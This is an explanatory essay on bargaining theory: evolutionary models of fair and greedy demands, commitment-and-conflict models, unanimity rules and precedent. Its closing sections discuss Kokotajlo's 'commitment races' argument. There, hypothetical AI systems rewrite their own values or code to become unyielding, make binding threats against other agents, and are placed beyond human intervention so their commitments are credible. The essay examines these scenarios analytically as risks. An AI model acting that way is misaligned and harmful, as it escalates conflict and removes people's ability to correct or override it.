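Demands stayed high for almost 10,000 rounds because the first recoveries led to new collapses. After a collapse, the population would often turn into a mixture of matching demands, some above half and others correspondingly below it. Flexible agents do well in such a mixture because they can reach agreement with both kinds. They spread, greedy agents followed them, and agreement collapsed again. This cycle repeated until one collapse happened to be followed by a population of fair agents, and the equal split then held to the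 end of the run. The number and length of the breakdowns varied a lot between runs, but Dawid and Dermietzel found that the alternation itself was very robust.

They then varied the strength of selection. An agent that reconsiders its strategy looks at k randomly chosen agents and copies the one with the highest earnings. Selection is weak at k = 5 and strong at k = 100, where every agent that reconsiders copies the best earner in the whole population. When all agents updated together every 50 rounds, the average payoff over 20 runs, out of a maximum of 0.5, was 0.297 under weak selection and 0.46 under strong selection. This means that about 41% of matches failed under weak selection and about 8% under strong selection.

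In the runs the paper compares, strong selection produced more collapses, but they were much shorter. A collapse can start when everyone is fair and two mutations happen at once, one producing a flexible agent and the other an agent that demands less than half. If the two meet, the flexible agent may earn more than anybody else, and then the whole population copies it and becomes vulnerable to greedy agents. The collapses were shorter because, when everyone copies the same agent, the population jumps quickly from one shared demand to another and soon lands on half, the only one of these demands that lasts. Strong selection also leaves less time for flexible agents to build up slowly among fair ones.

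Most of the other runs show the same tendency. The table gives the average distance between agents' demands and an equal split, so 0 would mean that everyone always asked for half.

| When agents update | k = 5 | k = 30 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together, every 50 rounds | 0.219 | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| All together, every 5 rounds | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.050 |
| Separately, every 50 rounds on average | 0.156 | 0.169 | 0.083 |
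| Separately, every 5 rounds on average | 0.131 | 0.073 | 0.041 |

The one increase from left to right, from 0.156 to 0.169, is not statistically significant. Updating more often usually helps too, because a population stuck in disagreement gets out of it sooner. The exception is when all agents copy the single best earner at the same time, because after only five rounds that agent may just have been lucky with its partners.

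So whether a fair norm lasts depends partly on how agents learn, which Ellingsen's condition leaves out. Fair norms had looked sturdier in earlier simulations. *Evolutionary Models of Bargaining* (Carpenter, 2002) compared simulated populations with the predictions of a standard learning equation. According to Dawid and Dermietzel, it used 1,000 agents and no mutations, the simulations mostly stayed close to the equation, and the equal split took hold if enough agents were fair at the start. But each strategy's share followed directly from its average payoff, which left little room for the chance drift towards flexibility that preceded the collapse in the smaller population.

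### When flexibility costs something

The analysis so far leaves out the effort a flexible agent needs to find out whom it is dealing with and work out a reply. Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, assume that rational agents' more sophisticated behaviour reduces their payoff. They show that however small this reduction is, a population can be evolutionarily stable only if it contains some rigid agents.

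In a simplified version of the argument, if everyone is flexible, each agent gets half the prize minus a penalty for being flexible. An agent that always demands half, without looking at its partner, gets the same half without the penalty, so its strategy spreads. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* has a similar result, in which penalties for complex strategies favour a simple fixed action as long as agents play only one game. Agents who play many different games also need a strategy that carries over from one to another, so a fixed position probably helps most where all bargains are similar.

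In Abreu and Sethi's model, rational agents can't immediately tell whether a partner is rigid, and they may pretend to be rigid themselves, which causes delay. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020), a survey of such models, explains that if a stable population contains rigid agents who demand some share α, it must also contain rigid agents who demand 1 − α. Those who demand 1 − α keep agents who demand more than α out of the population.

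Suppose the prize is again 10 and the population has no rational agents, only some who always demand 7 and others who always demand 3. Those who demand 3 get it from everybody, while those who demand 7 get it only from agents who demand 3. The two groups therefore earn the same on average when three sevenths of the population demands 3. A newcomer who demands 8 gets nothing, because even the agents who demand 3 won't accept the remaining 2, as a flexible agent would. A little rigidity can be enough to limit how much agents demand, though in this example everyone earns only 3 on average.

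When flexibility is costly, outcomes can be good or terrible. Fanning and Wolitzky report that for any α above one half there is an equilibrium in which the only rigid agents demand α and 1 − α, and that this equilibrium becomes efficient as α approaches one half. In the earlier version of the paper, Abreu and Sethi (2001), stable outcomes range from immediate agreement to the loss of the entire prize. Rigid agents are most common at the two ends of that range, where almost none or almost all of the prize is wasted. The outcome therefore depends more on what rigid agents demand than on how many of them there are.

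If being flexible slightly reduced an agent's payoff, flexible agents would earn less than fair ones as long as everyone split equally. This would also counteract the drift in Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations, and might keep the fair majority in place for longer. In a population of only 100, though, chance could easily outweigh a very small difference in payoffs.

### What greedy agents live on

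Adding flexible agents to a rigid population can cause clashes, even though only rigid agents clash. Dawid and Dermietzel's rigid-only populations settled on an equal split and rarely clashed, but long breakdowns occurred once the flexible strategy was added. A population of only flexible agents wouldn't clash either, until a greedy agent arrived. Giving way is sensible for each flexible agent, but together they let greedy agents earn enough to multiply. Agents who would rather lose a deal than take less than half deny greedy agents those earnings.

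This argument holds only if greedy agents are recognisable. Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, found that tough bargaining survives in a two-stage demand game, to the point where almost all of the prize may be wasted. In the ultimatum game, selection eliminates toughness unless the proposer can directly observe the responder's commitment to rejecting low offers. Tough responders who protect fair offers also survive only if their commitment is observable, so hiding commitments would remove helpful rigidity as well as harmful rigidity.

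Selection also need not produce extreme toughness. *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (Heifetz and Segev, 2004) models toughness as a bias that an opponent can observe and adjust to, which may raise the tough bargainer's actual payoff. It identifies a class of bargaining procedures under which the population ends up moderately tough. But moderation doesn't remove the basic trade-off. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017), which applies the idea to international relations, finds that evolved toughness wins better bargains but also causes more inefficient conflict.

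One kind of adaptability doesn't reward greed in the same way. In Abhimanyu Khan's model, agents respond to what people in general have recently demanded, not to their particular partner. Each agent looks at a sample of past demands and follows some rule for responding to it. The only neutrally stable outcome is that everybody demands half. Khan also shows that in any stable state agents behave as if they were rigid, although all of them are responding to what they see.

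This is encouraging, but the result depends heavily on one assumption. Khan assumes that an agent who has seen only one demand, x, will demand either x or the share that x leaves over. In a population where everyone demands half, both options are half, so every newcomer demands half too. The assumption excludes agents that demand the whole prize whatever they have seen, the type that caused the equal split to collapse in Dawid and Dermietzel's simulation.

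## Bargaining breakdown when both sides choose to commit

Selection can lead to clashes because it involves no foresight, but even negotiators who foresee that the other side may be about to commit may not hold back. Since the early 1980s, economists have modelled the choice of whether to commit, and in some of their models both sides knowingly risk a clash because neither can be sure whose commitment will hold.

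In these commitment models, both sides can end up with nothing even when each knows exactly what the other wants, an explanation of conflict that economists had mostly overlooked. *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, a survey chapter by Miettinen (2022), describes the more common view that two parties who know each other's interests will reach an efficient agreement, meaning one that wastes none of the prize. On this view, bargaining fails mainly because the parties have private information, such as the lowest price a seller would accept.

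### Not knowing how hard it will be to retreat

In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), the economist Vincent Crawford turned Schelling's informal argument into a mathematical model. Two parties announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each party either sticks to its own or accepts what the other has offered. A party that accepts incurs a penalty for backing down, called a revoking cost. Neither party knows these costs when making its demand. Before deciding whether to back down, each learns its own cost but not the other's.

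*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) gives a real example in which it became clear how much each side would lose by backing down only after both had made their demands. The Indian campaigner Anna Hazare and the Indian government publicly made incompatible demands about an anti-corruption bill when public opinion could have swung either way. Hazare then attracted unprecedented support and would have lost credibility with his supporters by retreating. The government had won less sympathy, so it had less to lose, and it backed down. If both sides had gained a large and determined following, neither could easily have backed down.

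Dutta also reproduces Crawford's result in a simpler model. Each side's revoking cost is either zero or more than the entire prize, and a side with the high cost never retreats. Suppose the prize is 10 and each side independently has a 20% chance of the high cost. In one equilibrium, both sides demand 6. In 64% of cases both can retreat, and they get 5 each. In 32% of cases only one can retreat, so it gets 4 and the other gets 6. In the remaining 4% neither can retreat, and both get nothing. Each side gets 4.8 on average.

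Both would do better if they each asked for 5, but this isn't an equilibrium, because a side that raises its demand to 6 while the other still asks for 5 gets about 5.3 on average. That side has a 16% chance of being the only one unable to retreat and only a 4% chance of deadlock, and it also gets a slightly better compromise when both retreat. Dutta shows that whenever the chance of a high revoking cost is below one half, every equilibrium includes some risk of disagreement.

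Weak commitments therefore make some risk of conflict unavoidable. When high revoking costs are likely, a side that raises its demand runs a large risk of deadlock, and Crawford found that efficient equilibria then typically exist. In Dutta's version, however, a risky equilibrium also exists, even when both sides are almost certain to face the high cost. If each side has a 90% chance of facing it, both can end up demanding 9.5, because each is offered only 0.5 and has little to lose by holding out.

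### Trying for the whole prize

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) found a much starker result in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*. In their model, each side either stays flexible or incurs a small cost c to attempt a commitment to some share of the prize. Each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability q, independently of the other side's. A side whose attempt fails remains flexible.

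If only one side's attempt to commit holds, the other side accepts whatever is left, even if that is nothing. If neither holds, the two sides reach the agreement they would have reached without trying to commit, which here is an equal split. If both hold and the demands are incompatible, the prize is lost.

To predict what the parties will do, Ellingsen and Miettinen repeatedly eliminate any choice that is worse than some alternative whatever the other side does. With a prize of 10, they first eliminate commitments to 5 or less, because staying flexible brings at least as much and avoids the cost of committing. Each side can then expect the other either to stay flexible or to try to commit to more than 5. Any two demands above 5 clash, so demanding 10 is better than demanding 7, because it clashes in the same cases and brings more in the others. This leaves only staying flexible and trying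 to commit to the whole prize.

This is the same ratchet as in the two-type model, but demands there took many generations to rise. Two negotiators can reach the highest demands before they meet, by reasoning about each other.

If the prize is worth 1 and the other side stays flexible, a side that also stays flexible gets 1/2. A side that attempts to commit gets the whole prize with probability q and half of it otherwise, for an average of (1 + q)/2. The attempt therefore adds q/2 on average, before subtracting its small cost.

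If the other side attempts to commit, a flexible side gets half when that attempt fails and nothing when it holds, for an average of (1 − q)/2. A side that also attempts to commit gets everything if only its own attempt holds, which has probability q(1 − q), and half if both attempts fail, which has probability (1 − q)². Its average is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)²/2 = (1 − q²)/2, so attempting to commit raises its average by q(1 − q)/2.

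Both gains are positive when 0 < q < 1. If the cost c is below q(1 − q)/2, each side does better by attempting to commit, whether or not the other does. Both therefore make the attempt, conflict occurs with probability q², and each side's expected payoff is (1 − q²)/2 − c. This agrees with the paper, in which conflict with probability q² is the only outcome left after all dominated strategies are eliminated.

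If the prize is 10 and commitment attempts hold 90% of the time, the average payoffs before subtracting the cost are as follows, with the row side's payoff first.

| | Column side flexible | Column side attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **Row side flexible** | 5, 5 | 0.5, 9.5 |
| **Row side attempts** | 9.5, 0.5 | 0.95, 0.95 |

This changes the game from Chicken, where the best reply to a firm opponent is to yield, to a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player has one choice that is better for them whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither made it. Here, that choice is trying to commit. When both sides try, they clash 81% of the time and get an average of 0.95 each, less than a fifth of what they would have had if neither had tried. But a side that held back on its own would average only 0.5.

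More reliable commitments make both sides worse off, again with a prize of 10 and before the cost:

| Chance that an attempt holds | Chance of conflict | Average payoff for each side | Gain from attempting if the other side does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4.95 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 25% | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 98% | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The last column also shows the cost at which a side would hold back if it expected the other to attempt commitment. At 99%, that cost is only 0.06. Miettinen accepts that the near-certain conflict in the bottom row depends on an almost perfect power to commit, which seems as unlikely as a perfect one. The middle rows are probably a better guide to real negotiations, and the losses there are smaller but still substantial.

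The prediction rests on fairly weak assumptions about the negotiators. Each side needs only to avoid clearly worse choices and expect the other to do the same, whereas in an ordinary equilibrium each must correctly guess what the other will do. The prediction doesn't require either side to misjudge or dislike the other, or to hope for a fight.

### Certain commitments and visible ones

Doubt about whether a commitment will hold makes conflict harder to avoid. If attempts to commit never fail, a side that expects the other to commit to the whole prize gets nothing whatever it does, so it may as well stay flexible and save the effort of committing. Committing is still the best reply to a flexible opponent, so the choice resembles Chicken again.

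Ellingsen and Miettinen find three possible outcomes in this case: one side takes everything, the other side does, or each side chooses at random whether to commit, and conflict is likely. For example, if the prize is 10 and committing costs 0.1, each side in the random outcome commits 98% of the time. They clash in about 96% of cases, and each gets 0.1 on average, the same as the cost of committing.

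The two lopsided outcomes are unfair but involve no fighting. Even a small chance that an attempt to commit will not hold can rule them out, provided that attempts use few enough resources. The side that would have got nothing has a reason to try committing too, since its own attempt may be the only one that holds.

The cost must be small but greater than zero. If commitment attempts were free and likely to succeed, both sides could commit to exactly 5, and neither would gain by changing. With any cost, each side would rather skip the commitment and take its 5 anyway, but if one side skips it, the other can try for 10.

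Conflict also depends on the two sides choosing without seeing each other's attempts to commit. Suppose attempts hold 90% of the time and one side tries for 7 instead of all 10. The other side would then average 3.2 by staying flexible, but only about 1.2 by trying for everything. The more moderate demand leaves it a share that it would risk by trying to commit. However, moderating a demand is pointless if the other side will not see it before deciding.

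According to Miettinen, later papers by Li and by Chung and Wood show that conflict disappears if one side's attempt to commit is visible before the other side chooses. The first side then demands as much as it can without making a counter-attempt attractive. In the 90% example, it could demand about 9.4 and leave 0.6, which is extremely unequal, but nothing would be lost. The second side has to see the exact size of the demand, and Miettinen notes that conflict returns if it sees only a blurred version.

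Conflict can also disappear when commitments are short-lived. In Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, the parties take turns to make offers and every commitment expires at the end of the round. The side whose turn it is has no use for a commitment, because it can simply propose what it wants. The other side commits to the largest share that the proposer would still rather give up than wait for another round. Only one side ends up committing, and they agree at once. (If commitments instead last for an unpredictable time, the parties may still agree, but after a delay.)

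### When backing down is a choice

In the models discussed so far, chance determines whether an attempt to commit succeeds. In many disputes, though, a party can always back down if it accepts a penalty, which it may know in advance. *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) studies bargainers with known penalties for revoking their commitments. The model has a single equilibrium, which is efficient, and a bargainer gets a larger share when each further concession from its demand adds a larger penalty.

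The parties avoid clashes here because they can foresee how a clash would end. If one side is going to yield, it does better to ask from the start for the share it will end up with and avoid the revoking cost. If neither is going to yield, either would do better to ask only for what the other's demand leaves.

Known costs of retreating also limit how much a side can safely demand. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, analyses a version of Muthoo's model in which, after incompatible demands, each side either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. Suppose the prize is 10 and retreating costs each side 1 for every unit it gives up. If the first side demands 8, the second can take the remaining 2, but it can also demand 4.5. The demands then exceed the prize by 2.5, so retreating would cost either side 2.5. The second side would get only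 2 by retreating, so it stands firm, while the first would get 5.5, so it retreats. The second side can commit easily because the first side's demand left it so little to gain by retreating.

A demand of 6 is safe from this tactic. To make its own retreat unprofitable, the second side would have to demand more than 8, and at that level the first side would have no reason to retreat either. In this example, either side's share can be anything from about 3.3 to 6.7. If the first side's revoking cost rises to 3 per unit while the other's stays at 1, the first side gets between 6 and 8. Commitment still affects how the total is divided, but none of it is wasted.

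*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models parties who can make new demands after a deadlock. They agree immediately if they would always renegotiate away from a wasteful plan, an assumption Dutta considers reasonable for bargainers who know each other well. Without that assumption, there are also equilibria in which they start with extreme demands and soften them over time.

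The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the parties know their revoking costs in advance, but even uncertain costs do not always lead to conflict. In the 2011 paper, Dutta allows the cost to take any value in a range, and both sides learn it almost exactly after making their demands. The probability that a commitment holds then depends on both sides' demands.

Suppose one side demands 8 and the other 6, and it turns out that either would face a penalty of 3 for retreating. The side that demanded 6 is offered 2, so retreating would leave it worse off than a deadlock. The side that demanded 8 is offered 4, so it would come out 1 ahead by retreating, and it gives way. If the penalty is below 2, either side would do better by retreating than by staying deadlocked, but the side that demanded 8 still yields because each side is slightly unsure of the exact penalty, and this uncertainty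 favours the smaller demand. If the penalty is above 4, neither side yields.

When two demands are incompatible, each side would therefore rather have made the smaller demand. Dutta finds that when both sides face the same uncertain cost, no pair of incompatible demands is an equilibrium. When their costs are independent, disagreement is still impossible if high costs are likely enough. Demanding the whole prize is never an equilibrium in this case.

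This differs sharply from the q² result because Ellingsen and Miettinen assume that an attempted commitment to the whole prize is just as likely to hold as one to 60% of it. In an earlier draft, Dutta questions why a party should have to back down with some fixed probability, whatever the other party does. If both sides have demanded everything and both are free to retreat, each would want to stand firm as soon as it expected the other to give way.

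The assumption is easier to defend when commitments fail for outside reasons. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) give the example of a country that has publicly tied its position in climate talks to its emissions per person. New scientific evidence then shows that these emissions are much higher than expected, which gives its negotiators an excuse to reconsider. Such an excuse could arise however much the country had demanded. A lost message or ambiguous instructions to a delegate would have a similar effect.

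So the danger of breakdown is greatest when luck decides whether a commitment holds, and smaller when the parties decide for themselves after seeing what they would lose by backing down. Most real commitments probably depend on both luck and choice. Miettinen says that anyone who applies these models needs to explain why a commitment's success is uncertain in the case at hand. He wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet cleanly tested this kind of commitment in the laboratory. Chlaß and Miettinen have since begun to do so in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025).

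Commitments can be wasteful even when the parties reach a deal. Miettinen describes a model by Leventoğlu and Tarar in which two parties make incompatible public demands and settle immediately, but must incur revoking costs to do so. An observer would see a quick agreement and could easily miss what the leaders lost at home.

### Unanimity and majority rule

Two-party bargaining always requires both sides to agree, but larger groups can choose whether to require unanimity. Miettinen and Vanberg examined how that choice affects commitment. At the start of each round in their model, every member can declare the smallest share they will accept. Each declaration binds with a fixed probability, for that round only. A randomly chosen member then proposes a division, and the others vote on it. If the proposal fails, a new round begins, but members are impatient and value a later agreement less.

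Suppose three members have to divide 9, and two of them have successfully committed to rejecting anything below 5. Under unanimity, the third member cannot make a proposal that passes, because the other two would need at least 10 between them. If two votes out of three are enough, the proposer needs only one of them and will choose whichever demands less. A more aggressive commitment then makes a member more likely to be left out of the deal, because someone who insists on 5 loses out to someone who would accept 4, who in turn loses out to someone who would accept 3.

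Miettinen and Vanberg find that any rule short of unanimity leads to immediate agreement, even one that requires all members but one. Under unanimity, an equilibrium with delay always exists, and delays grow longer as the group gets larger. An efficient equilibrium also exists, but only if commitments are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. In Crawford's model, too, waste was unavoidable only when commitments were weak. The published version, *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2025), concludes that unanimity is uniquely inefficient.

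Miettinen and Vanberg have bodies such as the European Union and NATO in mind. In 2019 the European Commission complained that the unanimity requirement had blocked key proposals on growth, competitiveness and fair taxation for years. Before Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO, the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, made a public announcement that expert observers interpreted as an attempt to extract concessions from other members. Miettinen and Vanberg say this appears consistent with an aggressive commitment. Such cases fit the model, but they could also have other explanations, such as a sincere objection to the proposal.

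Under majority rule, a majority can agree quickly at the expense of the members it excludes, a drawback that the model omits by design. Requiring unanimity guarantees that no decision makes any member worse off. Majority rule also does not help when a dispute has only two parties, because neither can turn to a less demanding partner.

### When one deal sets the terms for the next

Many parties bargain with each other repeatedly, and an agreement may serve as a precedent for later ones. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, models two players who divide a new prize in every period. Each player either stays flexible or pays a small cost to commit to demanding at least half. Commitments never fail in this model, and if they clash, that period's prize is lost. If both players stay flexible, they split the prize according to the status quo, meaning the division from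 the most recent period without a clash.

If the players bargain only once, any player who commits demands the whole prize, for the reasons that Ellingsen and Miettinen gave. Either one player takes everything, or both randomize and lose most of the prize. Pei assumes that each additional bit of the prize is worth less to a player than the last, so the total payoff is below its maximum even when one player takes everything without a fight. Repetition alone does not help, because if the status quo changes over time in a way that the players can't influence, they behave in each period as if it were the only one.

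The outcome can change when each period's division becomes the next period's status quo. Pei shows that equilibria then exist in which both players commit to exactly half in almost every period and realise nearly all of the possible benefit, provided that they are patient enough and committing reduces their payoffs by a small enough amount.

Precedents make it more tempting to demand everything. A player who does so when the other has not committed gets the whole prize now and nearly the whole prize in later periods. But this also gives the other player a strong reason to commit, and it almost always commits to half. A demand for everything therefore usually meets a firm demand for half, and the player demanding everything loses that period's share and gains no precedent.

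The players can't always commit to demanding half. If one did, the other could avoid the cost of committing by staying flexible. But if one always stayed flexible, the other would do best to demand everything. In equilibrium, both therefore occasionally stay flexible and occasionally demand the whole prize. The more patient they are, the more they gain when a demand for everything succeeds, so the less often they can stay flexible without making that demand the better choice.

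In Pei's model, a player who insists on half protects their own future share, so they have a reason to keep paying for the commitment. The fair agents in Ellingsen's evolutionary model, by contrast, gained nothing by holding out against greedy agents.

Patient players in Pei's model can settle on fair demands without punishing each other with long feuds. They respond only to the current status quo, and they waste very little whatever it is. But the result shows only that such equilibria exist. In other equilibria, once the status quo gives one player the whole prize, both players demand everything most of the time and lose nearly all of it.

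## The incentive to commit before the other side does

In the bargaining models above, either both sides choose at once, or one goes first and the other sees what it did. If agents can instead choose when to commit, each has a reason to bind itself before it learns what the other has done. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this incentive could draw advanced AI systems into disastrous conflicts. The argument concerns hypothetical agents, and Kokotajlo described its claims as strong but "vaguely stated and weakly held".

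### The argument step by step

The agents in question choose entirely by the consequences they expect. Such an agent does not care how its options came about, so a bad offer from a bully is worth as much to it as the same offer from bad luck. For agents like this, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent adapts to any credible commitment it has learned of. If the other side is bound to demand 7 out of 10, it takes the remaining 3.
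2. An agent therefore gains if others learn of its commitment before they make their own.
3. Two agents can each commit in ignorance of the other's commitment, and the two commitments may be incompatible.
4. The pressure to be first makes agents commit early, when they have thought less and know less about each other.
5. Agents may therefore lock in an outcome that is bad for all of them, although all would have gained by waiting.

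The first step is nearly a definition, since it describes the flexible agents of the earlier models. Experiments in which people turn down unfair offers show that people fit this description only partly. Given that step, the gain from committing first follows from the payoffs in Chicken. Schelling's buyer and seller, whose letters cross in the post, show how two parties can each commit before learning of the other's commitment. The argument depends most on the claim about early commitments, which has the least support. That claim depends on whether AI systems would bind themselves faster than they came to understand the danger, and Kokotajlo supports it by reasoning alone.

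In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think for a while about game theory and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war over commitments that both had meant as protection.

### Why "first" does not refer to the clock

Suppose agent A commits to a demand of 7 on Monday, and agent B does the same on Wednesday without having heard about A's commitment. A gained nothing by committing first, because B knew no more than it would have before A committed.

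Now suppose A can read B's program. On Monday, before committing to anything, A works out that B will bind itself to 7 on Wednesday whatever happens. If A yields to commitments it knows about, it settles for 3. B acts later but effectively moves first, because A's choice depends on B's and not the reverse. Kokotajlo describes this in terms of separate timelines, in which each agent learns about the other at its own pace and yields to whatever commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses.

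An agent can fall behind just by thinking about what the other will do. Kokotajlo considers the race to commit especially dangerous between agents that never communicate and act only on predictions of each other. Such agents cannot bluff, because the others can follow their reasoning, and they face constant pressure to commit before thinking further.

How quickly an agent should commit depends on what the other side is doing in the meantime. In an invented example, an agent can commit to demanding 7 now, or first check whether the other side has already made the same commitment. There is a 20% chance that it has. If it hasn't, it will see the agent's commitment in time and yield. An agent that commits now gets 7 in 80% of cases and nothing otherwise, an average of 5.6. An agent that checks first can commit to 7 if the other side hasn't, and take 3 if it has. If checking takes no time, this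 averages 6.2, so checking is better.

Committing blind is better than checking first only if the other side is likely to commit during the check. The chance that it has committed by the end of the check must rise from 20% to more than 35%. If each side also loses 5 in a clash, the chance must rise to more than 60%. An agent therefore hurries mostly because it expects the other side to hurry, and if two agents expect this of each other, both will hurry and confirm the other's expectation.

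### Reputation and agents that ignore threats

One objection is that giving in to a bully attracts more bullies, so sensible agents won't give in. Kokotajlo accepts that this usually holds in ordinary life. Even a child who thinks only of consequences will keep their lunch money if handing it over means losing it every day. But the stakes of a single dispute may be high enough to outweigh the effect on later ones, and some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against. A powerful system may also expect to meet few others that would learn it had given in.

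In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä also doubts that reputation is reliable, because most agents would rather be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they plan to do later. A clean record in small matters is therefore little evidence of how an agent will act in large ones. As the stakes rise, agents may also have fewer future dealings to protect, especially if one of them could eliminate the others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a broad survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, is more hopeful. It grants that an agent could build a reputation for carrying out threats, but only if it accepted the losses from doing so and escaped punishment afterwards. It suggests giving AI agents unique identifiers so that a record can follow them. Reputation probably restrains agents that trade with each other every day, but it is much weaker protection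 in a rare dispute with very high stakes.

Refusing threats can also weaken the incentive to commit first, because an agent known to ignore threats gives nobody a reason to threaten it. Enough agents who refuse any demand above 5 would make a commitment to 7 unprofitable, as fair agents did in Ellingsen's model. But a policy of refusal deters only those who learn of it before they commit. An agent that refuses someone already committed to 7 gets 0 instead of 3. An agent that plans to refuse therefore has its own reason to commit early. It also needs a definition of a threat, which others may not share.

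### Foresight and superior knowledge

A very capable AI system should see this trap if people can, but Kokotajlo replies that the system may make its commitments before it becomes that capable. Each agent benefits from committing sooner, even though the agents would do better collectively if they all learned more first. An AI system foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" might also fall for many similar arguments and be too incompetent to hurt anyone, which Kokotajlo would welcome but not count on.

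DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that even an agent that has thought of every contingency has an incentive to limit how much its decisions depend on the other side's. The problem is therefore not limited to careless commitments that overlook something obvious. DiGiovanni still expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, and objects mainly to how confidently some people argue for that view.

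The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an agent can easily resist the other side's influence by not simulating that side until after committing. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.) Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument and hoped only that the proposed method might keep a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

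Knowing more than the other side is an advantage in this race, but it doesn't guarantee the larger share. An agent that predicts others well can choose demands they will accept and avoid a clash. In the example above, checking first was worth 0.6 if it took no time. But knowledge can't win concessions from a program too simple to respond to anything. If such a program demands 7 from everyone, even a brilliant opponent that knows this with certainty and cares only about consequences will avoid the clash by taking 3. Power may matter more than either knowledge or timing, since a party that can simply take the resource has little need to bargain for it.

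### Updatelessness

Under most accounts of rational choice, an agent should revise its beliefs as it learns and then do whatever looks best. An updateless agent instead follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything, even when that policy now leads to a worse result.

Suppose an agent starts out believing that 80% of the agents it will meet can predict its policy. These would demand 7 from an agent that yields but split equally with one that refuses. The other 20% demand 7 from everybody. Yielding always earns 3, while refusing earns 5 in 80% of cases and nothing otherwise, an average of 4. The updateless agent therefore refuses, without having to bind itself beforehand, even when it knows it is facing one of the 20% and could get 3 by yielding.

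Some people think that updateless agents do not need to race to commit. An updateless agent can wait until a dispute arises, think it through with all the abilities it has by then, and do what it would have been best to commit to earlier. It gets the benefits of an early commitment without having to foresee every case.

But "best" here means best according to the agent's starting beliefs, which may be inaccurate. If 60% of the others in fact demand 7 from everybody, the refusing agent averages only 2. If the agent starts out convinced that nearly everyone will yield, its best policy is to demand 7 from everyone, and two updateless agents with that conviction will clash. The agent could learn more before fixing its starting point, but it may then learn of commitments that others have already made, so it again has a reason to commit early.

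Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. No real agent can work out every implication of what it believes, so it must decide how long to think before becoming updateless. In the 2023 post, DiGiovanni argues that updatelessness seems to solve the problem of overlooked contingencies but leaves the incentive to depend less on the other side. DiGiovanni's later work treats the resolution to become updateless as a commitment, which seems right for the study of conflict. The other side needs to know whether the agent's demand will respond to theirs, and it doesn't matter to them if the cause is a contract or a theory of rational choice.

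The whole dispute rests on thought experiments. Kokotajlo reports that he once resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he is now glad no human can make such a resolution binding.

### How AI systems could bind themselves

People are bad at binding themselves to carry out threats. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's often threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, though she couldn't have gone through with it. Kokotajlo asks the reader to imagine her with the power to make any threat credible. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, which is perhaps the best evidence against expecting commitment races. Kokotajlo replies largely that AI systems could bind themselves much more firmly by altering their own code, and adds that brutal threats and costly fights do happen among people, especially where no authority governs them.

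An AI system might commit itself by changing its own values so that yielding no longer appeals to it, or by building a successor to do the bargaining and letting others audit the successor's instructions. Its owners might also hand it a decision that they cannot take back. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that some commitments may be credible only as far as humans are unable to intervene. A state or company that wants others to believe its commitments therefore has a reason to remove its own people from the decision. According to the survey, if other parties can do the same, incompatible commitments and a commitment race may follow. In a large network, a few commitments could also set off many others.

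The survey's real cases involve automatic weapons rather than bargaining between AI systems. In the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. Its operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted the system. Giving a human a veto therefore doesn't guarantee control, though the survey still recommends keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions, restricting which commitments AI systems may make, and research into agents that can renegotiate. When the survey appeared in 2025, AI agents with the power to commit themselves were not yet widespread.

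Whether others would believe an AI system's commitments is a separate matter. Leskelä sorts the possible ways of making them believable and finds potentially serious drawbacks in all of them:

| Approach | How it would work | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Agents inspect each other's code or inner workings | Trained systems may be as opaque as brains, and an agent may have rigged something outside itself before the inspection |
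| Central arbitrator | A much more powerful system, built jointly, judges whether agents mean what they say | It may cost more to run than the agreements are worth |
| Networks of trust | An agent that both sides trust vouches for each to the other | Such links depend on shared histories and similar designs |
| Automatic devices | A simple mechanism reacts to a trigger in a way anyone can check | It cannot express complex terms and may go off by mistake |
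| Delegation | An agent with different aims bargains on its owner's behalf | The other side still has to verify those aims |
| Reputation and punishment | Breaking a commitment spoils future dealings or brings a penalty | Reputation means little when the stakes are high and few dealings remain |

Leskelä concludes that promises to cooperate may be easier to make credible than threats. Most of these methods require some work from the other side, and the target of a threat has no reason to help verify it. The exception is the simple automatic device, which suits destructive threats but can't represent a detailed trade agreement.

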